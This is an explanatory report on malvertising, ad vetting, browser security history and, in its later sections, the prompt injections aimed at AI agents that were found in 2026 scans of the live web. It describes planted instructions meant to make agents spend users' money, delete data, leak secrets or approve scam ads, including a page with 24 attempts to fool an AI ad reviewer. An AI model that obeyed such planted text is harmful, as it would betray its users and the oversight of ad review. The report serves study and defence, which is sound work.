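Websites could already prevent these redirects with the iframe sandbox attribute, which withholds chosen abilities from the content of one frame. It is separate from the sandbox that browsers use to protect the user's files. Zarras and colleagues found that none of the sites they crawled used the attribute, and concluded that site owners trusted their ad networks. It would have worked without anyone having to identify a malicious ad, so cloaking would have made no difference. But it would not have stopped an exploit for a browser flaw or a convincing fake warning.

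### Ad blocking and its cost

Users can also block ads altogether. An ad blocker compares each address that a page requests with a list of known advertising addresses and stops the requests that match, so it doesn't have to detect which ads are harmful. Zarras and colleagues call this the safest way for users to protect themselves.

The measurements by Li and colleagues suggest that ad blocking should work even when the blocker doesn't recognize the malicious server. They checked servers against EasyList, a list that ad blockers use, and a companion list of trackers. Almost 92% of the malicious servers were on neither list and did not belong to the site itself. But in the drive-by downloads that MadTracer found, the suspicious servers came after a recognized advertising server, so blocking the request to that server would have kept the browser from reaching the attack. This is an inference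 from the order of the servers, since neither team tested how many infections ad blocking prevents.

Ad blocking takes income from publishers, the sites that show the ads. Advertising is the main income for many free sites, and the industry's revenue was $42.8 billion in 2013, so the web would lose a large part of its funding if everyone blocked ads. Zarras and colleagues warn that this could have a domino effect on the internet's economy, but they don't estimate the loss. One reader who blocks ads for protection costs publishers very little, because advertisers paid between a few cents and a few dollars to show an ad a thousand times, according to Segura and Boyd.

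### The record in 2025 and 2026

Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* gives much larger figures than any crawl. Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads that year and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts. Most of these ads did not involve malware. The violations included trademark misuse and breaches of rules on alcohol and gambling. Google linked 602 million of the ads to scams.

Google stopped more than 99% of the 8.3 billion ads it identified as harmful before anyone saw them, so up to 83 million may have run before being stopped. The percentage leaves out harmful ads that Google never identified, so it isn't a detection rate. A network that missed half of all malicious ads could report the same percentage.

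The number of suspended accounts is also hard to interpret. PPC Land, a trade publication, calculated that it fell by about 36% from 39.2 million in 2024. Google attributes the fall to greater precision and says it made 80% fewer wrongful suspensions. That may be right, but the fall could also mean that more bad advertisers escaped suspension.

Independent measurements are narrower in scope but show which ads passed vetting. Over 24 days, Dekker searched Google for 605 brands, adding words such as "login" or "support", and collected 52,000 ads. Automated checks flagged 7.9% of them as abusive. About nine in ten of these came from marketers who advertised on a brand's name to collect a commission on visitors already looking for it, which costs the brand money but does little harm to the visitor. Only 84 of the ads collected, or 0.16%, led to domains that security tools flagged as malicious.

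The true share was probably higher, because those tools detect only domains that someone has already reported. In an earlier study that Dekker describes, Musteata and colleagues compared landing pages with a list of each brand's genuine domains and found 513 malicious ads among about 10,000. The study covered only 50 well-known brands, which may attract more impersonators than lesser-known ones.

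Dekker also found people renting out or reselling advertiser accounts that had passed Google's identity check, including some that had run tens of thousands of ads. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*, 98% of the ads seen on Google's platforms in Australia in 2025 came from verified advertisers. But a check establishes only who opened an account, and somebody else may be using it.

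Other parts of the ad business have little interest in vetting. In March 2025 Microsoft described a campaign that had reached nearly one million devices since early December 2024. It began on illegal streaming sites, which embedded malicious advertising redirects in their video frames to earn money from each view or click. The redirects led visitors through four or five layers to malware, most of it stored on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Better screening at a reputable ad network would not have helped, because the sites earned money from networks that dealt in malvertising. GitHub, which is outside the ad business, disrupted the campaign by removing the files.

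### Why a platform may accept doubtful advertisers

A platform that rejects an advertiser loses that advertiser's money, while users bear most of the harm from a bad ad. The best evidence of how a large company handled this conflict comes from internal Meta documents, which Reuters described in a series of articles in late 2025, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The documents mostly concern scams, not attacks on browsers.

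Meta had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. A spokesperson called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower but declined to provide it.

According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If the systems accurately gave 100 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent, about 90 would be frauds, and all 100 could continue to advertise. Meta charged such advertisers higher prices, which made it harder for them to win auctions but also made up for some of the lost income. The spokesperson said tests of this policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

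According to a February 2025 document, the vetting team also could not take actions that cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Meta disputes that this was a hard limit.

Resale weakened enforcement. Meta sold most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies, which let smaller agencies use their accounts. When automated systems flagged an ad from one of these accounts, it kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days. To test the arrangement, a Reuters reporter asked three smaller agencies for help running ads that the reporter told them would break Meta's rules, and all three agreed. The ads, which promised impossible investment returns, reached more than 20,000 people.

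Penalties could give ad companies more reason to vet ads. Segura and Boyd observed in 2016 that credit card companies compensate customers for fraud, whereas ad companies were not liable for the harm that malvertising caused. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta's handling of scam ads had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A confirmed breach could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover (Smalley, *European Commission*, 2026), which would be about $9.9 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue. In its documents, Meta valued the ads that showed clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion a year and expected penalties of no more than $1 billion. The company "firmly" rejects the Commission's finding, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram*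 (2026).

### How much vetting can achieve

The same documents contain some of the strongest evidence for vetting. In 2024 Meta set up a team to reduce scams and other banned ads from China. In the second half of that year, the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from such ads fell from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and let new agencies in, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. The company says the team was always meant to be temporary. Other conditions may also have changed, but the fall and rebound suggest that determined enforcement made a large difference.

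Identity checks also reduced scam ads. According to reporting collected by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta's own tests showed a drop of as much as 29% in places that required every advertiser to be verified. Taiwan's government reported a 96% drop in investment scam ads after it threatened heavy fines, but it had also begun scanning ads itself and collecting reports from the public, so the drop can't all be attributed to verification. Some of the harm moved elsewhere, because when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often in other countries. Meta estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

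So vetting can make malvertising more expensive and less common. But relying on it is risky because networks review so many ads that even a low error rate lets many harmful ones through. If a network reviews a million ads, 1% of them harmful, and catches 99% of those while wrongly rejecting 0.1% of the rest, it blocks 9,900 harmful ads and 990 harmless ones. The other 100 harmful ads get through, and each can appear on thousands of pages. Rejecting more borderline ads would let fewer harmful ads through but block more harmless ones, and both kinds of error cost the network money.

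Removing a malicious ad doesn't undo the damage it did before anyone noticed it. Yahoo's website showed malicious ads for several days around New Year 2014. Zarras and colleagues cite an estimate of 27,000 infections an hour, based on a typical infection rate of 9%. At 27,000 an hour, a network that took one day to respond would have allowed about 650,000 infections.

### Reviewing text addressed to an agent

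A prompt injection in an ad could lack most of the features these checks look for, since it needs no malware, exploit or link to a blacklisted domain. MadTracer didn't analyze the content of ads, so it could still detect an injection that arrived by an unusual path. But an injection in ad space bought directly from a large network would arrive by an ordinary path.

Attacks on people already provide a precedent. Dekker found ads for fake technical support that led to genuine pages on Facebook's and Microsoft's websites, where scammers had displayed a fraudulent phone number. A domain check would have passed these ads, because the harmful part was the instructions in the text.

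A reviewer would therefore have to judge the meaning of the text, and ordinary ads are full of instructions to buy, call or subscribe. Whether one of these is dangerous to an agent depends on facts the reviewer doesn't have, such as which model will read it, what the user has asked for and which accounts the agent can use. An invitation to start a paid subscription is harmless to most people, but an agent with a saved payment card could mistake it for part of its task and spend the user's money.

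The reviewer could show each ad to several agents and see whether any abandoned their tasks. The result would apply only to the agents and tasks tested, and a new version of a model might behave differently. The reviewer would also have to check the ad and its landing page in every form that agents receive, including screenshots, extracted text and the accessibility tree, and repeat the check whenever the content changed. Malicious advertisers could still use cloaking to show the reviewer harmless content and agents something else.

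An AI model can review billions of ads, but it is also exposed to prompt injection, and scans of the live web have found text aimed at AI ad reviewers. The published figures also don't show how often networks catch instructions meant for agents. Google sorts the ads it blocked into 16 categories, none specifically for such instructions. They might fall under "Abusing the Ad Network", the largest category with 1.29 billion ads, but the total doesn't show whether any of those ads were aimed at agents.

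The parts of vetting that don't depend on recognizing harmful content carry over better to browsing agents. A network can still withdraw an ad everywhere at once after someone reports it, and a verified account gives investigators a name to start from, even if the account is rented. Ad blocking also carries over, because if the harness removes ads before the model sees the page, nobody has to decide which of them contain instructions. It would miss sponsored text that a site serves as part of its own content.

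The cost to publishers is harder to predict. A site loses no income when an agent blocks an ad that advertisers would not have paid to show to an agent. But if advertisers come to value agents as customers, which depends partly on how agents respond to ads, blocking would reduce publishers' income, as it does with human readers.

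## The record of browser defences: what made drive-by downloads rarer

Advertising networks let some malicious ads through, and many owners of hacked sites were slow to clean them up, so browsers kept loading hostile pages. In 2012 drive-by downloads were an everyday risk for anyone with slightly outdated software. Today they are rare for most people, while attacks that persuade visitors to install malware themselves have become common. Browser makers have introduced several defences since 2012, and the evidence that they helped is much stronger for some than for others.

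### The trade in infected computers

An exploit kit is a package of attacks that runs on a web server. When a browser connects, the kit identifies the operating system, browser and plugins, then tries to exploit a flaw that combination is likely to have. If the attack works, the kit installs the program its customer supplied. Kits date back to at least 2006, and by 2012 they supported a trade. Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012) studied this trade in *Manufacturing Compromise*, using 77,000 malicious addresses, mostly on hacked sites. Those addresses led to 32 families of malware. One kit, Blackhole, ran on 29% of the final domains, which hosted the attack or the malware itself.

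Early exploit kits were sold like ordinary software. A licence for one called Phoenix cost $400 in 2009 and $2,200 by 2012. Blackhole's author instead rented out servers at prices from $50 an hour to $500 a month, with hosting, new exploits and support included. Customers who didn't want to find their own victims could buy infections. The sellers bought visits from website owners, and one service paid between $0.80 and $3.00 per thousand.

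These prices allow a rough estimate of what the traffic for one infection cost. If a thousand visits cost *c* and a share *s* of visitors become infected, that figure is *c* / (1000 × *s*). Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel showed success rates of 9% to 14%, which gives about 0.6 to 3.3 cents per infection. At a success rate of 1%, the cost would be 8 to 30 cents. The estimate leaves out the kit's rent, and the screenshots are anecdotal. But a defence that lowered the success rate would have made each infection more expensive, so it could hurt this business without stopping every attack.

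Most kits also relied on other people's discoveries. According to Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013), the crucial code in 18 exploits used by the top 20 kits came from security researchers, a security firm's blog or earlier espionage attacks. Software makers could often fix such flaws before many kits used them. But successful operators could afford better exploits. Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reported that Blackhole's author was buying custom exploits for a more expensive and closely held kit.

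*Browser Security* (Reis, Barth and Pizano, 2009) describes three defences in Chrome. Sandboxing was meant to limit the damage an attacker could do with a flaw, automatic updates to shorten the time users remained exposed to it, and Safe Browsing to reduce how often users met malicious pages.

### The sandboxed renderer

Most browsers before 2008 ran as a single program with all the user's privileges, so a flaw in the code that decoded images could give an attacker access to the user's files. Internet Explorer 7 could run with fewer privileges on Windows Vista, but an attacker who took it over could still read the user's files. Google released Chrome in September 2008 with a stricter design, which Barth, Jackson and Reis explain in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*.

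Chrome divided the work between a rendering engine and a more privileged part called the browser kernel. The kernel fetches a page and passes it to the rendering engine, which interprets the page, runs its scripts and produces a picture for the kernel to copy to the screen. The rendering engine runs in a sandbox, where Windows denies it almost all access to files and other programs. For anything else, it has to send the kernel a request, which the kernel can refuse.

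When a user uploads a file, for example, the browser kernel opens the window for choosing it and treats the choice as permission to upload that file. A hostile page that has taken over the rendering engine can't get a different file uploaded just by naming it. This protection depends on a person making the choice. If a browsing agent can operate the same window, an instruction on a page might lead it to choose a file and so permit the upload.

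To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues examined 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in the year to July 2008. Of these, 54 would have let an attacker run any code. In Chrome's design, 38 of the 54 (70%) would have been inside the sandbox. Another 11 would have been in the kernel, and more sandboxing would not have helped with eight of those, because they arose from requests that the browser had to make to the operating system anyway. The researchers could not classify the remaining five.

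The 70% figure is a prediction based on flaws in other browsers, and it assumes that the attacker cannot also break out of the sandbox. The team got one real test before release, when it found a flaw in the component that read XML, a common data format. The flaw let a page request content it should not have been able to read. The kernel blocked requests for the user's files, as intended, but fulfilled requests for content from other websites.

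The 2008 design did not try to protect websites from one another. An attacker who took over the rendering engine could obtain the cookies for every site and read the passwords saved in the browser. Plugins were a more immediate problem because they ran outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges. The design allowed this because sandboxing might have stopped existing plugins from working.

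Where the sandbox did apply, attackers needed a second flaw to escape from it. In November 2024 the security company ESET described an attack by a Russia-aligned group, RomCom, that infected visitors without a click. The group had combined previously unknown flaws in Firefox and Windows. Drive-by downloads are still possible, but an attack like this costs far more than a rented kit full of old exploits.

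### Automatic updates

Fixing a flaw protects only the people who install the fix. In mid-2008, 45% of internet users were not running the latest version of their browser. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, compared four browsers using the version numbers that the browsers sent to Google's servers. For each new release, they measured what share of the browser's daily users on the same major version were running it.

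| Browser | How it updated | Highest share on the new version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Checked every five hours and installed updates silently; the user only had to restart the browser | 97% |
| Firefox | Downloaded the update, then asked the user to install it | 85% |
| Safari | Updated through the operating system's update service | 53% |
| Opera | Sent the user to a website to reinstall the browser, which took about ten decisions | 24% |

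If each new version fixed a flaw that an exploit kit could use, then three weeks after release the kit could still have used that flaw against about 3% of the Chrome users and 76% of the Opera users. Firefox users updated a little faster than Chrome users in the first few days, probably because Firefox interrupted them. Chrome then overtook Firefox because it updated without needing users' agreement.

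The browsers had different users, which could explain some of the gap, and one of the researchers worked for Google. A comparison of two Safari updates is better evidence that the update method mattered. Version 3.1.1 reached 53% of users in three weeks, but version 3.2.1 reached only 33%. Apple had begun to require a recent version of its operating system, so many people could not install the browser update.

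Even perfect updating leaves users exposed until the maker learns of a flaw, and after a fix is released, until they restart their browsers. Updating also did little for software that the browser didn't update, such as plugins, which users often had to update one by one. The number of new flaws found each year in popular plugins more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2007.

### The removal of plugins

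Plugins such as Java and Flash let browsers run games, play video and display documents, but they also gave attackers a way around the browser's own protections. In *WebWitness*, Nelms, Perdisci and colleagues (2015) recorded malware downloads on a large academic network and traced how each one had happened. In 94% of the drive-by downloads they first studied, the exploit arrived in a format such as Java, Flash or PDF. Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016) named Flash, which was installed on more than a billion systems, as the software that exploit kits targeted most often.

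Browser makers restricted plugins gradually. Chrome began to include its own copy of Flash in 2010, so that the browser's silent updates covered it, and later put it in a sandbox. Browsers also started to require a click before running some plugins, so opening a page no longer activated them. In September 2015 Chrome dropped the old plugin interface that Java needed. Firefox did the same in March 2017, with an exception for Flash. Adobe ended support for Flash at the end of 2020.

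Removing a plugin protects users from all of its flaws, including undiscovered ones, and does not depend on identifying hostile pages. However, content that needs the plugin stops working. Browser makers could accept this because they had built video, animation and other features into the browser, and site owners had years to switch. There is no similar replacement for a browsing agent's ability to read text.

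### Safe Browsing and its warnings

Browsers regularly download a copy of Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous addresses. If a page's address is on the local copy, the browser checks with Google that the entry is still current. If it is, the browser covers the page with a warning, and the user can leave or continue.

Early laboratory studies suggested that people mostly ignored security warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to warnings in their own browsers in May and June 2013, using data they had agreed to share. Users clicked through 7.2% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome. So they heeded most malware warnings, even though they could dismiss them in one or two clicks.

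The difference between the browsers may have come partly from how they handled third-party content. If a page loaded a script or advertisement from a listed address, Firefox silently blocked that item and showed the rest of the page, while Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning. Akhawe and Felt suspected that people were more likely to dismiss a warning about a site they knew and trusted. This could also explain why Chrome's rate varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week, while Firefox's hardly changed.

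A warning helps only if the address is already on the list. If a list covered 80% of visits to malicious pages and users dismissed 23.2% of the warnings, it would prevent about 61% of the visits. Actual coverage is hard to establish because attackers moved quickly. Grier and colleagues found that the domains at the end of the chain received traffic for a median of only 2.5 hours. Safe Browsing listed 22% of these domains themselves, typically after they had been receiving visitors for 17 hours. Google had caught the rest through pages earlier in the chain.

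Those earlier pages were better targets for a blocklist. A hacked page often led to the exploit through a separate domain, which supplied the code injected into the page and which attackers changed less often. In WebWitness, blocking these domains would have protected almost six times as many potential victims as blocking the domains that served the exploit or malware. Yet only six of the 52 that the researchers found ever appeared on the public blocklists they monitored.

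Near the end of the study, Safe Browsing recognized domains connected with only four of 34 drive-by downloads. The researchers could record only downloads that had gone ahead, not any that Safe Browsing had prevented, so these figures don't measure its failure rate.

### Site isolation

By the 2010s, much of what an attacker might want was in people's web accounts, which Chrome's original sandbox didn't protect. Google responded with site isolation, which became the default on desktop computers with Chrome 67 in mid-2018. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes a five-year project that changed or added about 450,000 lines of Chrome's code.

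Site isolation addresses two kinds of attacker. The first uses a flaw to take control of a renderer, the sandboxed process that displays pages. Before site isolation, a hostile page could make a victim site, such as a bank, load in the same process. The attacker could then read the bank's page from memory, or pose as the bank and request its cookies from the privileged part of the browser.

The other attacker can't control the renderer but can read its memory. Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploit the way processors save time by running instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. This leaves traces that a script can use to work out data the same-origin policy should keep from it. The attacks don't require a flaw in the browser, so browser makers can't patch the cause.

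Site isolation protects against both by keeping other sites' data out of the process:

1. **One site per process.** Chrome works out which site each document belongs to and gives it a process reserved for that site. A site here is broader than an origin, so a company's mail and shop pages can share a process if they are on the same registered domain. Isolating every origin would have risked breaking pages that change their origin while running, which accounted for up to 13.4% of page loads.

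2. **Separate processes for frames.** If a newspaper's page has an advertisement from another site in a frame, the article and the advertisement run in different processes. Chrome passes permitted messages between them. A further process combines their pictures on the screen, so that neither can read what the other looks like.

3. **Blocking data from other sites.** Pages may load images and scripts from elsewhere, and a hostile page could abuse this to request a private document. Even if the document failed to display, its contents would already be in the hostile page's process. Chrome therefore examines responses from other sites and holds back web pages and two common data formats, XML and JSON. Servers often label files wrongly, so it also checks the start of the file. This blocks less than 1% of responses, whereas relying on the labels alone would have blocked 20% and broken many sites.

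4. **Checks outside the renderer.** The privileged part of the browser keeps a record of which site each process belongs to. If a process requests another site's cookies or passwords, Chrome can refuse and shut it down.

Browser makers had also tried to stop memory-reading attacks directly, by making clocks less precise and changing how browsers ran scripts. Reis and colleagues thought neither defence could be complete, and some of the script changes slowed certain tasks by up to 15%. Site isolation is designed to keep anything worth stealing out of the process's memory, in case an attacker manages to read it.

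The researchers identified 94 flaws reported between 2014 and 2018 that let an attacker get around the same-origin policy, and concluded that site isolation would protect against such flaws, within its limits. Chrome received nine such reports in the six months before site isolation launched and two in the six months after. These numbers are small and count reported flaws, not attacks. People who search for flaws may also have moved on to other targets.

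The feature's performance overhead is better documented, because Google compared equal-sized groups of users with and without it. The median number of renderer processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each was smaller, and total memory use rose by 9% to 13%. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to begin showing content. Going back to a recently visited page took up to 28% longer, although that was only 50 milliseconds. Tests on single pages showed larger increases, and one site with many frames used 89% more memory when it was the only page open.

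Chrome's site isolation still had several gaps in 2019. Images, video and scripts from other sites still entered the page's process, and Chrome could miss private data in formats it did not check. Site isolation did not protect different origins within one site from each other. It also relied on the operating system and processor to keep processes apart, and some versions of Spectre and Meltdown could defeat that separation. Phones did not yet have site isolation because they had less memory.

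Site isolation does not prevent the first compromise either. An attacker who takes over a hacked forum's process can still do anything the forum's own page could do, including reading what the user types there, but can no longer easily reach the user's bank and email. A browsing agent can carry data between the forum and the email even though each has its own process, so Google has since extended isolation to Chrome's agent.

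### Defaults and optional protections

Users got sandboxing, silent updates and site isolation without having to choose anything, and nearly all websites kept working unchanged. Other protections depended on each site's developers. The best-known is Content Security Policy (CSP), which lets developers specify where scripts on their pages may come from. The browser blocks all other scripts, including code that a stranger has inserted into a comment.

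In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google searched an index covering more than a billion host names and found Content Security Policies on about 1.7 million, or less than 0.2%. On over 99% of those hosts, the policy gave no protection against cross-site scripting. Many developers had allowed all scripts written directly into the page, which would include any that an attacker injected. Others had approved outside domains that hosted something an attacker could misuse, which was true of 14 of the 15 most commonly approved domains.

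Adoption has grown since. The 2024 Web Almanac found CSP on about 19% of hosts, though this can't be compared directly with the earlier figure because the Almanac covers sites that people visit. About four in five hosts still had no policy more than ten years after browsers began to support CSP. Publishers similarly neglected the iframe sandbox attribute, which could have stopped ads from redirecting readers.

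A good policy takes work because the developer has to list every script the site needs, often rewrite old code, and update the list when an advertising company changes its suppliers. A policy that is too strict breaks the site at once, but nothing visible happens if it is too loose. Chrome's designers had the same problem when deciding how to block data from other sites. They could have asked developers to label private files, but sites that did nothing would have remained unprotected.

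### Why drive-by downloads declined

Several changes overlapped, and the police were also pursuing the people behind the kits.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2008 | Google releases Chrome with a sandbox and silent updates |
| October 2013 | Russian police arrest Blackhole's author |
| September 2015 | Chrome drops the plugin interface that Java needs |
| June 2016 | Angler, then the leading kit, disappears after Russian police arrest members of the Lurk gang, which ran it |
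| Mid-2018 | Chrome turns on site isolation for desktop users |
| December 2020 | Adobe ends support for Flash |

Sandboxing cannot have been enough by itself to cause the decline, because the trade in exploit kits was thriving four years after Chrome's release, when plugins still ran outside the sandbox and many people used other browsers. Site isolation can't explain the decline either, since it came two years after the largest kit had gone. It protected accounts from the more skilled attackers who remained.

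Arrests clearly mattered, but their effects varied. After Blackhole's author was arrested, other kits took over its customers. Grier and colleagues had warned in 2012 that many kits were ready to replace any one that disappeared. After Angler vanished, smaller kits continued but none took its place. One plausible reason is that by 2016 browsers had begun to restrict the plugins on which the kits depended, which left less business to take over. Criminals had also found other profitable ways to deliver malware, such as email attachments.

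The defences also reinforced one another, so it is impossible to attribute a fixed share of the decline to each. Suppose that an exploit kit infects 12% of visitors and that updates, plugin restrictions and warnings each independently halve the rate. Together they reduce it to 1.5%, so an attacker needs eight times as much traffic for each infection. The first measure introduced would appear to prevent six infections per hundred visits and the last only 1.5, even though all three are equally effective.

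Of these measures, restricting plugins is the most likely to have had a large effect on exploit kits, because so many attacks used plugins. But nobody ran a controlled trial comparing similar users with and without plugins. The evidence on updates shows that more people received fixes, and the evidence on warnings shows that people heeded them, but neither directly measures how many infections were avoided.

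### The turn towards deceiving people

In its first six months, WebWitness identified 164 drive-by downloads and 41 cases of social engineering, in which the attacker persuades a person to download the malware. Drive-by downloads therefore made up 80% of the attacks that began in the browser. This is only a rough baseline, because the researchers recorded one network during off-peak hours. The set they later used to train their classifier also contained 191 cases of social engineering, and WebWitness does not explain where the additional cases came from.

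Most attacks of both kinds began with a web search, including about 64% of the drive-by downloads and 60% of the deceptions. People who met a drive-by download had typically searched for something ordinary and clicked on a hacked site. Those who were deceived had more often been looking for pirated films or software, and saw a message that they needed an extra program. Malicious ads played a part in about 25% of the drive-by downloads and 40% of the deceptions.

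Ten years later, the reports are mostly about deception. The Center for Internet Security, which monitors the networks of American state and local governments, detected SocGholish more often than any other malware in early 2025. SocGholish spreads through hacked websites that show visitors a fake browser update. The trick exploits the habit of updating, which browser makers had encouraged. Silent updates ought to make such a message suspicious, but many users do not know how their browser updates itself.

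A newer technique called ClickFix uses a fake error message or human-verification check to persuade visitors to run a command on their own computer. ESET's threat report for the first half of 2025 found that ClickFix detections had risen by more than 500% in six months and that the technique accounted for nearly 8% of the attacks the company blocked. According to Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*, 47% of the attacks that the company's security analysts had notified customers about began with ClickFix.

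The two percentages measure different things, since ESET counted attacks that its software stopped automatically, while Microsoft's analysts deal with more serious cases that other protections may have missed. If ClickFix is good at getting past automatic defences, it would be more common among Microsoft's cases. Both companies sell security products. Neither figure can be combined with the WebWitness data to give a trend. Deception was also common before drive-by downloads declined, as the fake antivirus campaigns of 2011 show, and its share may have grown partly because drive-by downloads became rarer.

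Attackers now have good reason to prefer persuading people to run a command themselves. The command runs outside the browser's sandbox with the person's own permissions, so the attacker doesn't need to buy an exploit. Safe Browsing can help if it has already listed the page. An employer can do more by preventing most staff from running such commands, which works even when someone believes the page.

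## Scans of the live web for instructions aimed at AI agents

Some web pages already contain text meant to manipulate the AI systems that read them. Between March and October 2026, at least six teams published searches of the live web for such text. News reports about these searches often conflate the presence of the text, AI systems' exposure to it, and any resulting harm.

A scan of web pages can establish only that an instruction is present. It can't show exposure, meaning that an agent read the instruction, or harm, meaning that the agent obeyed it and someone lost money, data or something else of value. Exposure doesn't always lead to harm, because an agent may ignore the instruction or lack the power to carry it out. Evidence of exposure has to come from agents or the servers they visit, and evidence of harm requires a victim, or at least a log of what the agent did.

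### Searches of a public archive

Three of the teams used Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. In *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, Google describes a three-step search. Software first picked out pages containing phrases known from earlier prompt injections. Google's Gemini model then judged the purpose of each passage and whether it fitted the surrounding text, and finally people checked the results. Google needed the later steps because most matches from a simple phrase search were in articles and research about prompt injection.

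Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as a request that the AI change its tone. Some site owners told AI systems how to summarize their pages, promoted their own businesses or tried to keep AI systems away. A few instructions were meant to obtain private data, and others to delete files on the user's computer. Google thought the destructive ones were unlikely to work, and most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google found no significant use of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

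Google repeated the scan on several monthly archives and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the counts, so readers can't rule out chance, which could easily explain a rise from 25 cases to 33 but not one from 2,500 to 3,300.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 archive for 3,963 known phrases. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website). Reviewers then checked the 27,860 matches, labelling similar ones in groups, and rejected more than half, again mostly because the text only discussed prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million and one host in 87,000.

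The researchers then added about 3,300 instances from two search services that index internet-connected servers. Because they searched these services specifically for prompt injections, the additions can't be used to estimate how common such text is, but they show more fully what it is for. An instance can have more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
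| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and protecting material as defensive. But the full collection covers only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 of them carried text of both kinds. Much of the disruption therefore probably came from site owners who wanted to spoil their pages for companies that collect text with AI. Only 157 instances, on 24 hosts, contained commands that could damage a system.

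The researchers attributed the text in the Common Crawl sample to site operators on 179 of the 285 hosts, to people posting comments and similar messages on 81, and to contributors of longer content, such as job advertisements, on 25. User comments make up only 1.8% of the total when counted by instance instead of by host, because an operator can put the same sentence on thousands of pages.

The most recent scan of web pages, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), examined only the technical information that servers sent with 217 million pages, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 archive. Nearly 8,000 sites addressed AI systems there, almost all of them only to point to another resource. Thirty sites attempted a prompt injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. A week later Andrews's company, Signals Corps, reported on 113,457 sites that publish a file specifically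 for AI systems, and found injection attempts in two of the files.

### Cases found by security companies

Signals Corps sells protection for AI agents, and the companies behind the next three studies sell defences against prompt injection, so all of them benefit if customers are alarmed. They can still find attacks that a public archive misses, because they collect data through their own products and investigate individual cases.

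In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, which uses the company's own monitoring data. The most common aim of the instructions, in 28.6% of cases, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. The aim was to destroy data in another 14.2% and to get content past an AI moderator in 9.5%. Unit 42 doesn't say how many cases these percentages represent. It describes twelve in detail, including four meant to make an agent spend money, for example on running shoes or a donation. Others promoted a fake betting site, recommended a job candidate or asked for favourable reviews of a spa.

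The group rates an instruction's severity by what its author wanted, because the group has little information on which attacks succeed. It therefore rates an instruction to delete a database as "critical", even if no agent with database access ever reads the instruction.

Unit 42's most striking case, first reported in December 2025, is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The scammer needed to get past the reviewer to reach the intended victims, who were ordinary shoppers. Scammers already had reason to attack ad reviewers, so this kind of prompt injection could be profitable even if nobody used a browsing agent. Unit 42 calls the case a "bypass" of ad review in one of its headings, but it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a reviewer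 in actual use.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found in April 2026. Two were attempts to get money. One of these, which asked for $5,000, is also among Unit 42's twelve cases, so adding the companies' lists together would count it twice. Several of the other pages seem much less serious than their labels. One that Sewani classes as a denial-of-service attack instructed the AI to refuse questions about the page and offer a poem instead. Another, listed as the theft of a secret key, looks like a puzzle from a hacking competition.

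*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Zscaler, July 2026) provides the clearest evidence of an organized attempt to make money. One site posed as the documentation for a programming tool and tried to make AI agents pay $3 for a worthless licence, which it also offered to human programmers. Its operator had pushed it up the search results, so an agent looking for help with the tool was likely to find it. Zscaler linked the site to nine similar ones through a GitHub account. One of the nine was the running-shoe site that Unit 42 had described in March as a separate case, which suggests that pages listed separately can have the same operator.

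Zscaler's second case was a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and was designed to make AI systems treat it as the real one. An agent that did so might recommend the site to its user, putting that user at risk.

### Evidence of exposure and harm

None of the six studies identifies a real user's agent that read one of these instructions and did damage, though some of the teams ran their own experiments.

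| Study | Source of pages | Instructions found | Evidence about agents or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | The company's monitoring data | Twelve cases described; total not given | None |
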